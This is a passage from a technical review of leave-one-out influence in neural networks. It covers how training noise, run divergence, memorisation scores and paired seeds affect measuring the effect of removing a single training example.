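One possible reason is that the test ignores the pairing. Shared starting weights cancel some of the noise in the mean difference, but V still contains all of it, which makes t too small. This would outweigh the inflation only if the paired losses correlated at more than 0.98, assuming all 50 models on a side were independent, or at more than 0.996 if only the ten runs were. Such correlations are conceivable for small networks whose training sets differ by one image, but the calculation behind the tables may instead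 differ from the published formula. Either way, the p-values do not reliably measure how many pairs have a real effect.

### Significance is not size

Even a correct p-value would be a poor measure of how large an example's effect is, because it also depends on the number of runs. In the earlier case, the expected LOO effect was 0.002 and the seed noise was about 0.05. If three experiments each happened to measure exactly 0.002, the p-value would be about 0.93 with ten independent runs on each side, just under 0.05 with 5,000, and below 0.0001 with 20,000.

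Averaging also hides how p-values vary between pairs. A mean p-value of 0.33 could arise because a third of the pairs have no detectable effect, with p-values near 1, and the rest have clear effects, or because every pair is moderately uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues' plots of the distributions show that pairs do differ. In most of the experiments with convolutional networks, some pairs had low p-values, while the vision transformer had practically none.

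They recommend testing attribution methods only on these low-noise pairs, whose LOO effect stands out from the training noise, and using attribution only where the noise is likely to be low. They say attribution cannot be used on a model that has no such pairs.

The first half of the advice is sensible, since scoring a method against pure noise doesn't measure how good the method is. But choosing pairs by p < 0.05 is risky. Among 135,000 pairs with no effect, a correct test would still select about 6,750. Pairs are also more likely to pass when chance has exaggerated their measured effect, so using the same runs for selection and as the ground truth will overstate the effects. It would be safer to select the pairs with one set of seeds and measure their effects with another.

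The threshold also conflates two kinds of reliability. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trustworthy pair as one whose effect is much larger than its standard deviation across runs, which depends on the model and the data, not on the number of runs. But they test whether the *mean* effect differs from zero, and with enough runs any pair with a nonzero mean will pass, even if its effect can't be seen in a single retraining. Passing this test is enough for someone interested in the expected LOO effect, but predicting what would happen to one particular model requires an effect that is large relative to its standard deviation.

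A pair that fails the test may just need more training runs, which weakens the advice to give up on attribution when no pair passes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out (LOO) as "not broken, just noisy" and argue that influence functions did poorly against LOO retraining in earlier work because that work used too few samples.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements. They predicted the effect of removing each example by unrolled differentiation, which traces the effect of slightly lowering that example's weight through every training step. They then compared the predictions for a fixed query with the results of actual retraining. In individual runs, the correlation was close to zero, and the distributions of outputs for different removals were almost identical. But the correlation between predicted and measured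 means rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with several hundred. The full-data and reduced-data runs had independent seeds, so pairing cannot explain the agreement. The predictions were also made without the retrained models, so they could not have matched those models' averages if the averages were pure noise.

Even the tiny concrete network needed many seeds, which shows why the earlier studies had so much trouble with 10 or 20 models. More recently, *LoRIF* used 50 paired seeds in its single-removal experiment.

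## Training runs that differ by one bit or one weight

Using the same seed for both runs cancels training noise only if the runs stay close together. In a deep network they often diverge, even when they share every random choice and differ only by one training example. Removing the example changes the weights slightly, and later training steps can amplify the change until the runs differ about as much as two runs with different seeds.

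Let σ² be the variance of an output across seeds, and ρ the correlation between the output with z and the output without z when both runs use the same seed. The variance of the paired difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Pairing removes almost all the noise when ρ is close to 1, but is no better than using independent seeds when ρ is close to 0. In the second case, measuring the expected LOO effect takes many more runs.

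### How a small shift grows or shrinks

Suppose two runs share a seed, but one gives training example z a weight of zero. The runs are identical until the first batch that contains z. The batch gradient is the average of B per-example gradients, so z contributes g/B to it, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. With step size η, the two runs' weights differ by η·g/B after that step.

From then on both runs use the same batches, but they compute their gradients at slightly different weights. Let δ(t) be the difference between the weights after t steps. If H is the Hessian of the batch loss, the two gradients differ by about H·δ(t), which gives

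δ(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH) δ(t)

where I is the identity matrix. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derive this from a standard result about dynamical systems. In one dimension, H is a single number h, and each step multiplies the shift by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, a shift of 0.001 develops as follows:

| Curvature h | Factor per step | Shift after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
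| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.0026 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 0.058 |

The shift shrinks when the curvature h is between 0 and 2/η, which is 20 here. If the curvature is higher, each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. If it is negative, the loss bends downwards like the top of a ridge, and two points near the top move apart. A convex loss never has negative curvature, so the bound for logistic regression could assume that shared steps never push two runs apart.

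The loss L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 shows how this can change the final model. It has minima at θ = −1 and θ = 1 and a local maximum at 0, where the curvature is −1. With η = 0.1, a run that starts at 0.001 comes within 1% of θ = 1 in about 100 steps, while a run that starts at −0.001 ends up near −1, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to about 2. The effect of a small change can also depend on when it happens. If the first run has already reached 0.9 when something moves it by 0.002, the shift shrinks toward zero because the curvature there is positive.

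In real networks, the loss is steep in some directions, curves downwards in others and is almost flat in many. In a flat direction the factor is close to 1, so a shift persists but has little effect on the loss.

Language models usually train with AdamW, which stores running averages of past gradients and of their squares. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the recursion to include these averages. Removing an example changes the averages as well as the weights, so two runs with identical weights can still separate. In the paper's experiments, perturbing either average separated the runs about as much as perturbing the weights did.

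### Changing the last bit of one weight

Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would make training runs differ as much as a new seed does. They trained a 14-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with every random choice fixed. In each of 100 runs, they picked a different weight in the first layer and moved its starting value to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They also trained 100 models for each ordinary source of randomness.

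| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Everything | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Changing one bit had almost the same effect as changing the seed. In a pair of runs that Summers and Dinneen followed closely, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both models were about 90% accurate, although they still differed from each other.

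In linear models, by contrast, changing one bit altered none of the test predictions, and the weights stayed close to their original path throughout training. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. The effect also appeared in larger networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection and in a small language model. It was weaker on MNIST, where two runs that differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30% of the test digits, compared with 0.56% for runs with different seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated the CIFAR-10 result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

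Summers and Dinneen concluded that any randomness that changes the weights at all causes at least this much variability. They did not test removing an example, but the same reasoning applies. In their setup, the step size at the tenth step is about 0.014 and the batch size is 512, so leaving out an example whose gradient has length 1 would shift the weights by about 0.00003. That is roughly 50,000 times as far as the one-bit change in the example above. This suggests that removing an example seen early in training would change about as many of this network's predictions as a new seed would, however carefully the experimenter paired the runs.

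### Loss barriers and the first steps of training

Two models that disagree on 10% of images might still lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. The usual test is to move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and watch the loss. For weights θ and θ′, the loss barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

In the two-valley example, the loss is 0 at both −1 and 1 but 0.25 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 0.25. Two networks with a barrier of about zero are linearly mode connected. Researchers usually take this to mean that the networks share a basin, although that is an extra assumption.

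Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how long training stays sensitive to noise. They copied a network at different points in training, trained the copies with different data orders and augmentations, and measured the barrier between the trained copies. Copies made at the start generally ended in different basins, except for a small network on MNIST, while copies made after an early period of training ended in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues connect this with a finding by Fort and colleagues (2020) that a network trains approximately like a linear model after the early phase.

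In these experiments, the two copies receive different noise at every step after the split. Kwok and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of one disturbance at one moment, so they removed all other differences:

1. Train a network for t steps and copy it.
2. Add a perturbation of a chosen size to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
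4. Compare the finished networks.

Without a perturbation, the two copies came out identical. This design is close to a paired leave-one-out experiment, except that an artificial shift replaces the one caused by removing an example. Some perturbations pointed in a random direction, while others followed the gradient of a randomly drawn batch, so the latter resemble an extra training step.

In the main experiments, Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps and averaged each result over three runs. At the start of training, a perturbation along a batch gradient produced a large barrier even when it was only 0.01% of the size of the initial weights. They then applied perturbations at this scale to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights. Perturbing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier, and the resulting change was well below the noise from GPU rounding.

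This sensitivity fell quickly during training. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations 0.5% of the way through, after about 125 steps, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through, only perturbations of around 10% of the initial weight scale left a barrier. The direction of the perturbation hardly mattered at the start, when both kinds led to high barriers, but it mattered later.

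Kwok and colleagues tested whether the barriers could be explained by a reordering of hidden units. They used an algorithm that rearranges one network's units to match the other's, but the barriers did not fall. The algorithm may have missed a better match, although it does somewhat reduce barriers between networks with different starting weights. The perturbed networks' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barrier was higher. These results suggest that the perturbed networks had learned different functions.

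Summers and Dinneen's results seem to conflict with the idea that the sensitive phase is short. They trained networks identically for some epochs, then let the seeds differ. When the first 50 of 500 epochs were identical, the final accuracies still varied almost as much as when the seeds differed from the start, and the variation declined only gradually as they moved the split later.

This could be because new seeds disturb the run at every remaining step, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed it once. The measurements also differ, since networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual examples. For attribution, this means a run can settle into its basin early while its output on a particular query remains undetermined for a long time.

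### Warm-up, width and pre-training

Most training schedules begin with a warm-up, during which the step size rises from near zero to its maximum. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made the ResNet more stable. This fits the recursion, since a smaller η slows the growth of a shift on a ridge and allows higher curvature before the steps overshoot. A wider and shallower network was the most stable of the variants Kwok and colleagues tried, while the Adam optimizer made training less stable. Even the wide network with the long warm-up had barriers when perturbed at the start of training.

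The effect of batch size is unclear. In the main text, Kwok and colleagues report that quadrupling the batch size improves stability and that weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, reduces stability. An appendix reports the opposite for both. A larger B should make the shift from one missing example smaller, because g is divided by B, but this does not determine how much later steps amplify the shift.

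Pre-trained image networks were far more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from the final pre-trained weights, perturbations of up to 1% of the initial weight scale left no measurable barrier. The fine-tuned networks still ended well apart, with a distance between their weights of 39.4 after a perturbation of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning and 40.4 after one of 1%. The runs may have drifted apart along nearly flat directions within a single basin.

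More pre-training did not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint had the highest barriers. They found a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight model OLMo on school mathematics problems. They suggest that prolonged pre-training may make a model brittle, but did not test this explanation.

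### Is training chaotic?

Researchers often call the early phase of training chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so a much smaller difference takes only somewhat longer to reach the same size. At a growth rate of 10% per step, a difference of 0.001 reaches size 1 in about 72 steps, and a difference a million times smaller takes about 217.

Kwok and colleagues tracked the barrier and the distance between the runs' weights during training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable. A short burst of rapid growth would explain this if it ended once the runs were too far apart for the linear recursion to hold, but Kwok and colleagues leave the cause open.

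Distance and barriers were also less closely related than the early experiments suggested. They rose together in ResNets trained from random weights, but had little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models. "Chaos" is a reasonable name for the extreme sensitivity at the start of training, provided it isn't taken to mean that differences grow at a constant rate or that every disturbance leads to a new basin.

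### One row of text in GPT-2

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested the effect of changing a real training example. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from scratch, using eight seeds and four versions of the data for each seed. At step 200 of 9,536, three of the versions replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. The passage was about a real stand-in drummer for the Beatles in one version, about an invented Beatles pianist in another, and made of random characters in the third. The fourth version, the twin, kept the original row. The four runs with the same seed had bit-identical weights until that step, and they used the same batches and deterministic arithmetic afterwards.

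The initial disturbance was about as large as the g/B rule predicts. A row containing one of the prose passages had a gradient of length 2.15, and dividing by 256 gives 0.0084. The swap, which removes one row's gradient and adds another's, changed the batch gradient by 0.0107, or about 2% of its length.

By the end of training the two runs were far apart in weights:

| | Changed row against twin | Two different seeds | Ratio |
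|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 235 | 533 | 44% |
| Loss barrier (nats) | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3% |

Speck and Shepard conclude that the changed row moves the model within its basin but not out of it. The barrier of 0.148 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms) is small compared with the one between seeds. At its peak, though, the loss is high enough to raise the model's perplexity, a standard measure of its uncertainty about the next word, by about 16%. Whether the two models share a basin therefore depends on how high a barrier one allows within a basin.

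The 3% figure may also understate the effect. Changing the seed here changes the starting weights, so the networks probably arrange their hidden units differently, which raises the barrier between them even if they compute similar functions. Runs with the same starting weights but different data orders would be a fairer comparison.

The distance grew quickly and then levelled off. For the invented pianist, it was 1.38 after 50 steps, 8.72 after 100, 220 halfway through training and 237 at the end. If it had kept growing at the rate between steps 50 and 100, the runs would have been as far apart as two seeds by about step 210. The random characters led to almost the same distances as the prose, so one can infer very little about what was in the row from the size of the final shift.

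By contrast, Speck and Shepard detected what models learned from a passage fifty steps after the swap, but not at the end of training. At fifty steps, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other prose passage in its place. The advantage was 0.039 nats for the pianist passage and 0.044 for the drummer passage, and it appeared under all eight seeds. At the end of training, the test would probably have detected an advantage of the original size for the pianist passage. For the drummer passage, it could reliably detect only effects above 0.079 nats, so the original advantage might have persisted unnoticed.

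### Sensitivity later in language-model training

In work on large language models, "divergence" often has a second meaning: a loss that rises sharply and does not recover. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differ only in their seed, two of which diverged in this sense. The runs that Liu and colleagues studied separated from each other even though their losses were smooth.

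Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. They perturbed saved checkpoints by a nominal 0.00001 and continued training the original and the perturbed copy on the same batches. When they perturbed the checkpoint from step 2,000, the two copies' most likely next words differed in 35.7% of cases after 200 more steps, although the average loss barely changed. The copies gave different answers to 28 of 200 questions on a test of physical common sense, yet both scored 56.0%. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed none of the 200 answers.

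The most sensitive checkpoint was at step 2,000, 1,500 or 3,500, depending on the seed, which is much later than the ResNet's sensitive phase. Step size best predicted how far the two copies' updates separated, with a correlation of 0.98 across ten checkpoints from one run. This again fits the recursion, but both step size and sensitivity change during a run, so the correlation does not prove that one causes the other. Liu and colleagues followed the copies for at most 2,000 steps and did not measure barriers, so their result does not contradict the early stabilization that Kwok and colleagues found.

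A larger, pre-trained model was much less sensitive. When Liu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-weight OLMo model, perturbations changed its most likely next word in only 2.3% of cases. In a separate experiment with a different optimizer, perturbations changed it in at most 1.9% of cases and a different stream of training data changed it in 8.7%, so a small perturbation was not equivalent to a new data order in that model.

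### Examples seen early and late

Removing an example that first appears early in training should be more likely to produce a different model, because its absence shifts the weights while they are most sensitive. This is an inference, since none of these experiments removed the same example at several points in training. Hyland and Tople suspected this effect when a few of their changed examples moved the weights about as far as a new seed did.

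Image classifiers go through much of their dataset early in training. In Kwok and colleagues' training, the first 125 steps used 16,000 images, almost a third of CIFAR-10. Training lasted 64 epochs, so every image had appeared within the first 1.6% of the run. Removing any image therefore disturbs the run near the start and again in every later epoch.

Large language models often train on a passage only once, so the timing should matter more. Removing a passage from late in training, when the step size is small, should leave the run close to its original path. The passage's effect would also have less time to fade. Paired seeds should then cancel more of the noise, and the measured difference should reflect the passage more than the amplified disturbance. Speck and Shepard made their only swap at the end of warm-up, when the step size was at its maximum, so their results cannot confirm this.

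An example's content may matter less than the disturbance it causes. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) held data order and augmentation fixed so that any instability had to come from differences in the data itself. Speck and Shepard report that Hepburn et al. concluded that these differences act like additional gradient noise.

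### Different answers with the same accuracy

Models that have diverged can be almost equally good overall. Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. But the seeds that did best on those test images had little advantage on others. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

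The reason is that errors on different images were almost independent. The networks classified test image number 776 correctly in 36.2% of runs and number 796 in 60.7%. If these results were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs. They were both correct in 21.83%. Each uncertain image behaves like a separate biased coin, and over a whole test set the flips mostly average out. A simulation of 10,000 such coins, one for each test image, predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points in accuracy, very close to the observed value.

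Networks trained for only 4 epochs instead of 64 did differ substantially in overall quality, as did fine-tuned copies of BERT-Large. Jordan's ImageNet classifiers were nearly equal in accuracy on ordinary photographs but varied much more on sketches of the same objects.

On a single query, the random variation between seeds does not average out. Suppose removing a training image lowers the model's chance of classifying image 776 correctly by one percentage point. With independent seeds, an experimenter would need about 18,500 runs with the training image and as many without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. If the removal lowered the chance by ten points, about 185 runs of each kind would be enough.

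## Examples whose removal stands out from training noise

Removing some training examples has an effect large enough to detect despite training noise. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, searched three image datasets for such examples and found many, but most of the large effects were on the network's prediction for the removed image itself.

They define two scores. The memorisation score of a training example z, which consists of an image x and a label y, is

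mem(z) = P(correct on x; trained with z) − P(correct on x; trained without z)

where "correct" means that the network's answer is y, and the probabilities are over seeds. The influence score replaces x and y with a test image and its label. The memorisation score is therefore the influence of z on itself, or its self-influence. Both scores are expected LOO effects that use accuracy in place of loss.

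When an example has a high score, the effect of removing it usually shows up in a single retraining. If the score is s, z goes from right to wrong in at least a fraction s of with-and-without comparisons, whether the seeds are paired or independent, so with a score of 0.9 this happens at least nine times out of ten. Smaller effects are harder to see in one comparison. If removing an image lowers the chance of a correct answer on a query from 60% to 45%, two independent runs will show a change from right to wrong 33% of the time and from wrong to right 18% of the time.

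### One set of models for every example

Measuring these scores directly would take far too many runs. A standard error of σ requires about 1/σ² retrainings for each example, so a standard error of 0.1 for 50,000 images would take about five million. Feldman and Zhang instead used the same models to score every example:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times, with a new subset each time.
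3. For each training example, split the networks into those that had it and those that did not.
4. Subtract the second group's accuracy on the image of interest from the first group's.

Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 were trained on any given image and 1,200 were not. Suppose a photograph of a bicycle is labelled "bee". If 99% of the networks trained on the photograph predict "bee" and 5% of the others do, its memorisation score is 0.94, with a standard error of less than 0.01. The same networks can be used to calculate the scores of all the other images.

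Which other images are included also adds noise, but this averages out along with the seed noise. In the worst case, when networks get the query right half the time, the standard error is about 0.017 with 4,000 networks and 0.024 with 2,000.

Using subsets also changes the score from the effect of removing z from the full dataset to the average effect of adding z to a random subset. These effects differ for duplicates, although Feldman and Zhang call their estimates essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences. Suppose the training set contains two identical copies of an image, and a network classifies the image correctly only if it trains on at least one of them. Removing either copy from the full dataset has no effect. But 30% of the random subsets lack the other copy, so each copy gets a score of about 0.3.

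### How many effects stood out

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. They counted a training image and a test image as a high-influence pair if the two had the same label, the training image's memorisation score was at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
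| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Memorisation was much more common than influence on other images. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% had scores of at least 0.3. But only about one in 5,000 of CIFAR-100's five million pairs of a training image and a test image with the same label was a high-influence pair.

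The pairs were also repeatable. Feldman and Zhang ran the whole procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time, and found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other, and many of the rest were probably close to the threshold. By contrast, Wang and Jia found near-zero agreement between leave-one-out rankings on CIFAR-10. Using other network designs with similar accuracy also led to similar images, so these effects depend much more on the data than on a particular seed.

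Feldman and Zhang also retrained on CIFAR-100 after removing every training image in the high-influence pairs. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points. The affected images accounted for 2.38 of those points, so the removal barely changed accuracy on the other 9,112 test images.

This experiment removed all the influential images together, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing just one, and duplicates could have inflated some of the scores. But 774 of the 888 test images had only one influential training image. If that image had a duplicate in the training set, the duplicate would normally have passed the threshold too.

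According to Feldman and Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2019) had earlier looked for MNIST training images that influenced individual test images and found none. The 35 pairs on the same dataset show that a direct search can easily miss real effects when they are rare.

### Why unusual examples mostly affect themselves

Image classifiers usually classify almost all their training examples correctly, including the unusual ones. The first term of the memorisation score is therefore close to 1, and the score depends mainly on whether a network trained on the rest of the data can predict the example's label.

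Suppose the training set has hundreds of ordinary bicycles and one penny-farthing. Each ordinary bicycle has a score near zero because the network can still learn to recognise it from the others. The penny-farthing has a high score because the network may no longer recognise it as a bicycle if we remove it. The network may also get a penny-farthing in the test set wrong, but its answers on most other images will stay the same. The bicycle labelled "bee" also has a high score, because nothing else in the data would lead a network to that label. But learning the wrong label is unlikely to help with any correctly labelled test image.

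The images that Feldman and Zhang inspected fit this account. Those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, while those with scores near 0 included clearly typical ones. Training images with an influence above 0.4 on a test image were almost always near-duplicates of it or came from the same set of photographs. In most pairs with weaker influence, the two images also looked alike. MNIST had few influential pairs because its digits vary less and each class has many more examples.

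*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proposes an explanation for why networks memorise. If rare types make up much of the data, a network has to learn some of them from a single example. It often cannot distinguish a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it does best by fitting both. Feldman proves a lower bound on the error of a network that fails to fit its rare examples.

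Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster than full retraining. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. Those layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer did not remove its effect on them.

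### How many networks the estimator needs

In the 2022 workshop study *How many trained neural networks are needed for influence estimation*, Doubov, Cao and colleagues tested how the estimator's results depend on the number of networks. They concluded that it needs many networks, but that training noise makes the exact number hard to determine. The number also depends on how difficult the test image is.

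The number of networks needed to detect an effect depends on the query's difficulty, because a right-or-wrong answer varies most when its probability of being right is near 50%. With millions of pairs of training examples and queries to search, a reasonable threshold for an effect is five times its standard error. If each network trains on 70% of the data and networks get the query right half the time, detecting an effect of 0.15 requires about 1,300 networks, and detecting an effect of 0.01 requires about 300,000. If networks get the query right 99% of the time, detecting an effect of 0.01 requires about 12,000. Feldman and Zhang's experiments could therefore find large effects but not typical ones, and a pair that missed their threshold may still have a small effect.

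### Leave-one-out unfairness

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, found that removing one person's data often changed predictions about other people. They argue that such changes are unfair in settings such as lending, because a decision about one applicant should not depend on whether an unrelated person happened to be in the training data. They define the leave-one-out unfairness of a person x as

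LUF(x) = max |P(answer k for x; trained on S) − P(answer k for x; trained on S∖i)|

where S is the training set and the maximum is over every training example i and every possible answer k.

For each dataset, researchers in one study trained a baseline network and 100 others (50 for a dataset of faces), each with one training example removed. The prediction changed in at least one of these networks for about 7% of people in German Credit, a dataset of credit applications, 10% in the Adult census data, and 77% of pairs in the face-matching data. With linear models, far fewer predictions changed, except on the faces, and nearly all the changes were in uncertain predictions.

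In one case from the census data, the removed record belonged to a 39-year-old service worker who had left school after 11th grade. A network trained with his record predicted, with a confidence of 0.87, that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. A network trained without it predicted that she did not. Removing his record changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the data.

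Black and Fredrikson measured effects in a single run, which helps explain why these results seem to conflict with the rarity of high-influence pairs. They fixed the seeds and starting weights and turned off the randomness in GPU operations, so every probability in their definition became 0 or 1. In one sense, this separates the effect of the removal from that of the seed, because the networks would have been identical without the removal. The face experiment is an exception because it sampled new pairs of faces during training, but a smaller dataset with fixed pairs gave similar results.

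Their design does not show that the removed person's data has a consistent effect. Removing any example disturbs training, and Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of one weight can alter as many predictions as changing the seed. It is also unclear from the main text whether the remaining examples kept their order. If the program reshuffled the shorter list, the new order could account for many of the changed predictions.

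Black and Fredrikson's comparison with 100 new seeds supports this interpretation. New seeds changed somewhat more predictions than removals did on German Credit and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), and somewhat fewer on Adult and a dataset of brain recordings. Black and Fredrikson also repeated the removals under several seeds and found broadly similar rates of unfairness, but removing the same person could still change different predictions under different seeds.

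Many of the removals probably changed the same unstable predictions. If each of 100 removals changed a random 0.5% of predictions, about 39% of predictions would change at least once, and at 2% per removal, 87% would. On the Adult dataset, only about 10% did. The prediction for the woman may therefore have been sensitive to many small disturbances, of which removing the service worker's record was just one.

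Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, treated seeds and removals as two sources of inconsistent predictions. They let several networks vote and gave no answer when the vote was too close. With ten networks per vote, the answers were consistent across both kinds of change, and in most cases they gave no answer for only 1% to 5% of inputs. Voting makes decisions less arbitrary, but it does not prove that the changes in prediction were noise, because each network in the removal experiment was trained without a randomly chosen example, and the vote would hide even a repeatable effect of one example.

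### Counterfactual memorisation in language models

Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the memorisation score to language models and called it counterfactual memorisation. According to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), they define it as the average performance on a text of models trained with that text, minus the average for models trained without it. Both averages are over random subsets of the data as well as training noise. According to *TRAP* (2026), two models trained on the two halves of a random split are enough to give an unbiased but very noisy estimate for every text.

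In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. The pairs included 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates whose answers differed by a word or part of a word.

Training on a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 nats on average. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, each token became about four times as probable. The largest influence on a unique record, typically its own, was about nine times the second largest. The scores were also reliable. Meeus and colleagues divided the models into groups and scored the records separately in each. As the groups grew, the rankings soon agreed almost perfectly, and with 500 models per group the scores barely varied.

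Near-duplicates lowered the self-influence to 0.495 nats, because a model that lacked one version had usually seen others. But the models reproduced answers with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the original text) of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. A model can therefore memorise a document's content even if removing that document has little effect. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, one image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

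Each run fine-tuned a pre-trained model on about 750 records for three passes, which makes an effect unusually easy to find. Other texts can have much smaller effects. In *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), which compares memorisation across languages, more than 95% of the Spanish texts had counterfactual memorisation scores below 0.02.

The effect was also small in the GPT-2 runs of Speck and Shepard, where the changed row was one of about 2.4 million. By the end of training, the benefit of having seen a passage was no longer detectable, at an estimated 0.0095 nats for the invented pianist and −0.0093 nats for the real drummer.

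However, another of their comparisons may show a lasting effect. At the end of training, models with a changed row differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen, in the same direction under all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift common to the changed runs. But the changed rows also shared about 830 tokens of surrounding text, and the test presented the passage inside that text, so the models may have retained something from the rest of the row. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

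## GPT-2 trained 2,550 times to measure single removals

Most training examples affect other queries far less than Feldman and Zhang's influential images do. An experimenter can still measure a small effect by training with and without the example under many seeds and averaging the differences. The number of runs this takes depends mainly on how much of the noise cancels when paired runs share a seed.

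### How many pairs of runs are enough

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If the output on the query has variance σ² across seeds both with and without z, and paired runs have correlation ρ, the covariance is ρσ². This gives the earlier formula for the variance of a paired difference:

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Averaging over n pairs divides this variance by n, so the standard error of the average difference is √(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n).

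An effect usually counts as significant at the 5% level if the measured average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the measured average would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, known as 80% power, the true effect δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Since 2.80² is 7.84, the number of pairs needed is

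n ≈ 7.84 · 2σ²(1 − ρ)/δ²

Suppose a new seed typically moves the loss on the query by σ = 0.05, and removing z changes it by δ = 0.001 on average:

| Correlation ρ between paired runs | Standard deviation of one paired difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 39,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 19,600 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 3,920 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 392 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | about 40 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of pairs needed only when the two runs in a pair are almost perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number needed compared with no correlation, while raising the correlation from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the number needed by a factor of ten.

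Larger datasets make the effect of a single removal much harder to measure. In the influence-function formula, the effect of one example is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. If ten times as much data makes δ ten times smaller and leaves σ and ρ unchanged, the experiment needs 100 times as many pairs, and each run also takes ten times as long.

### When pairing stops helping

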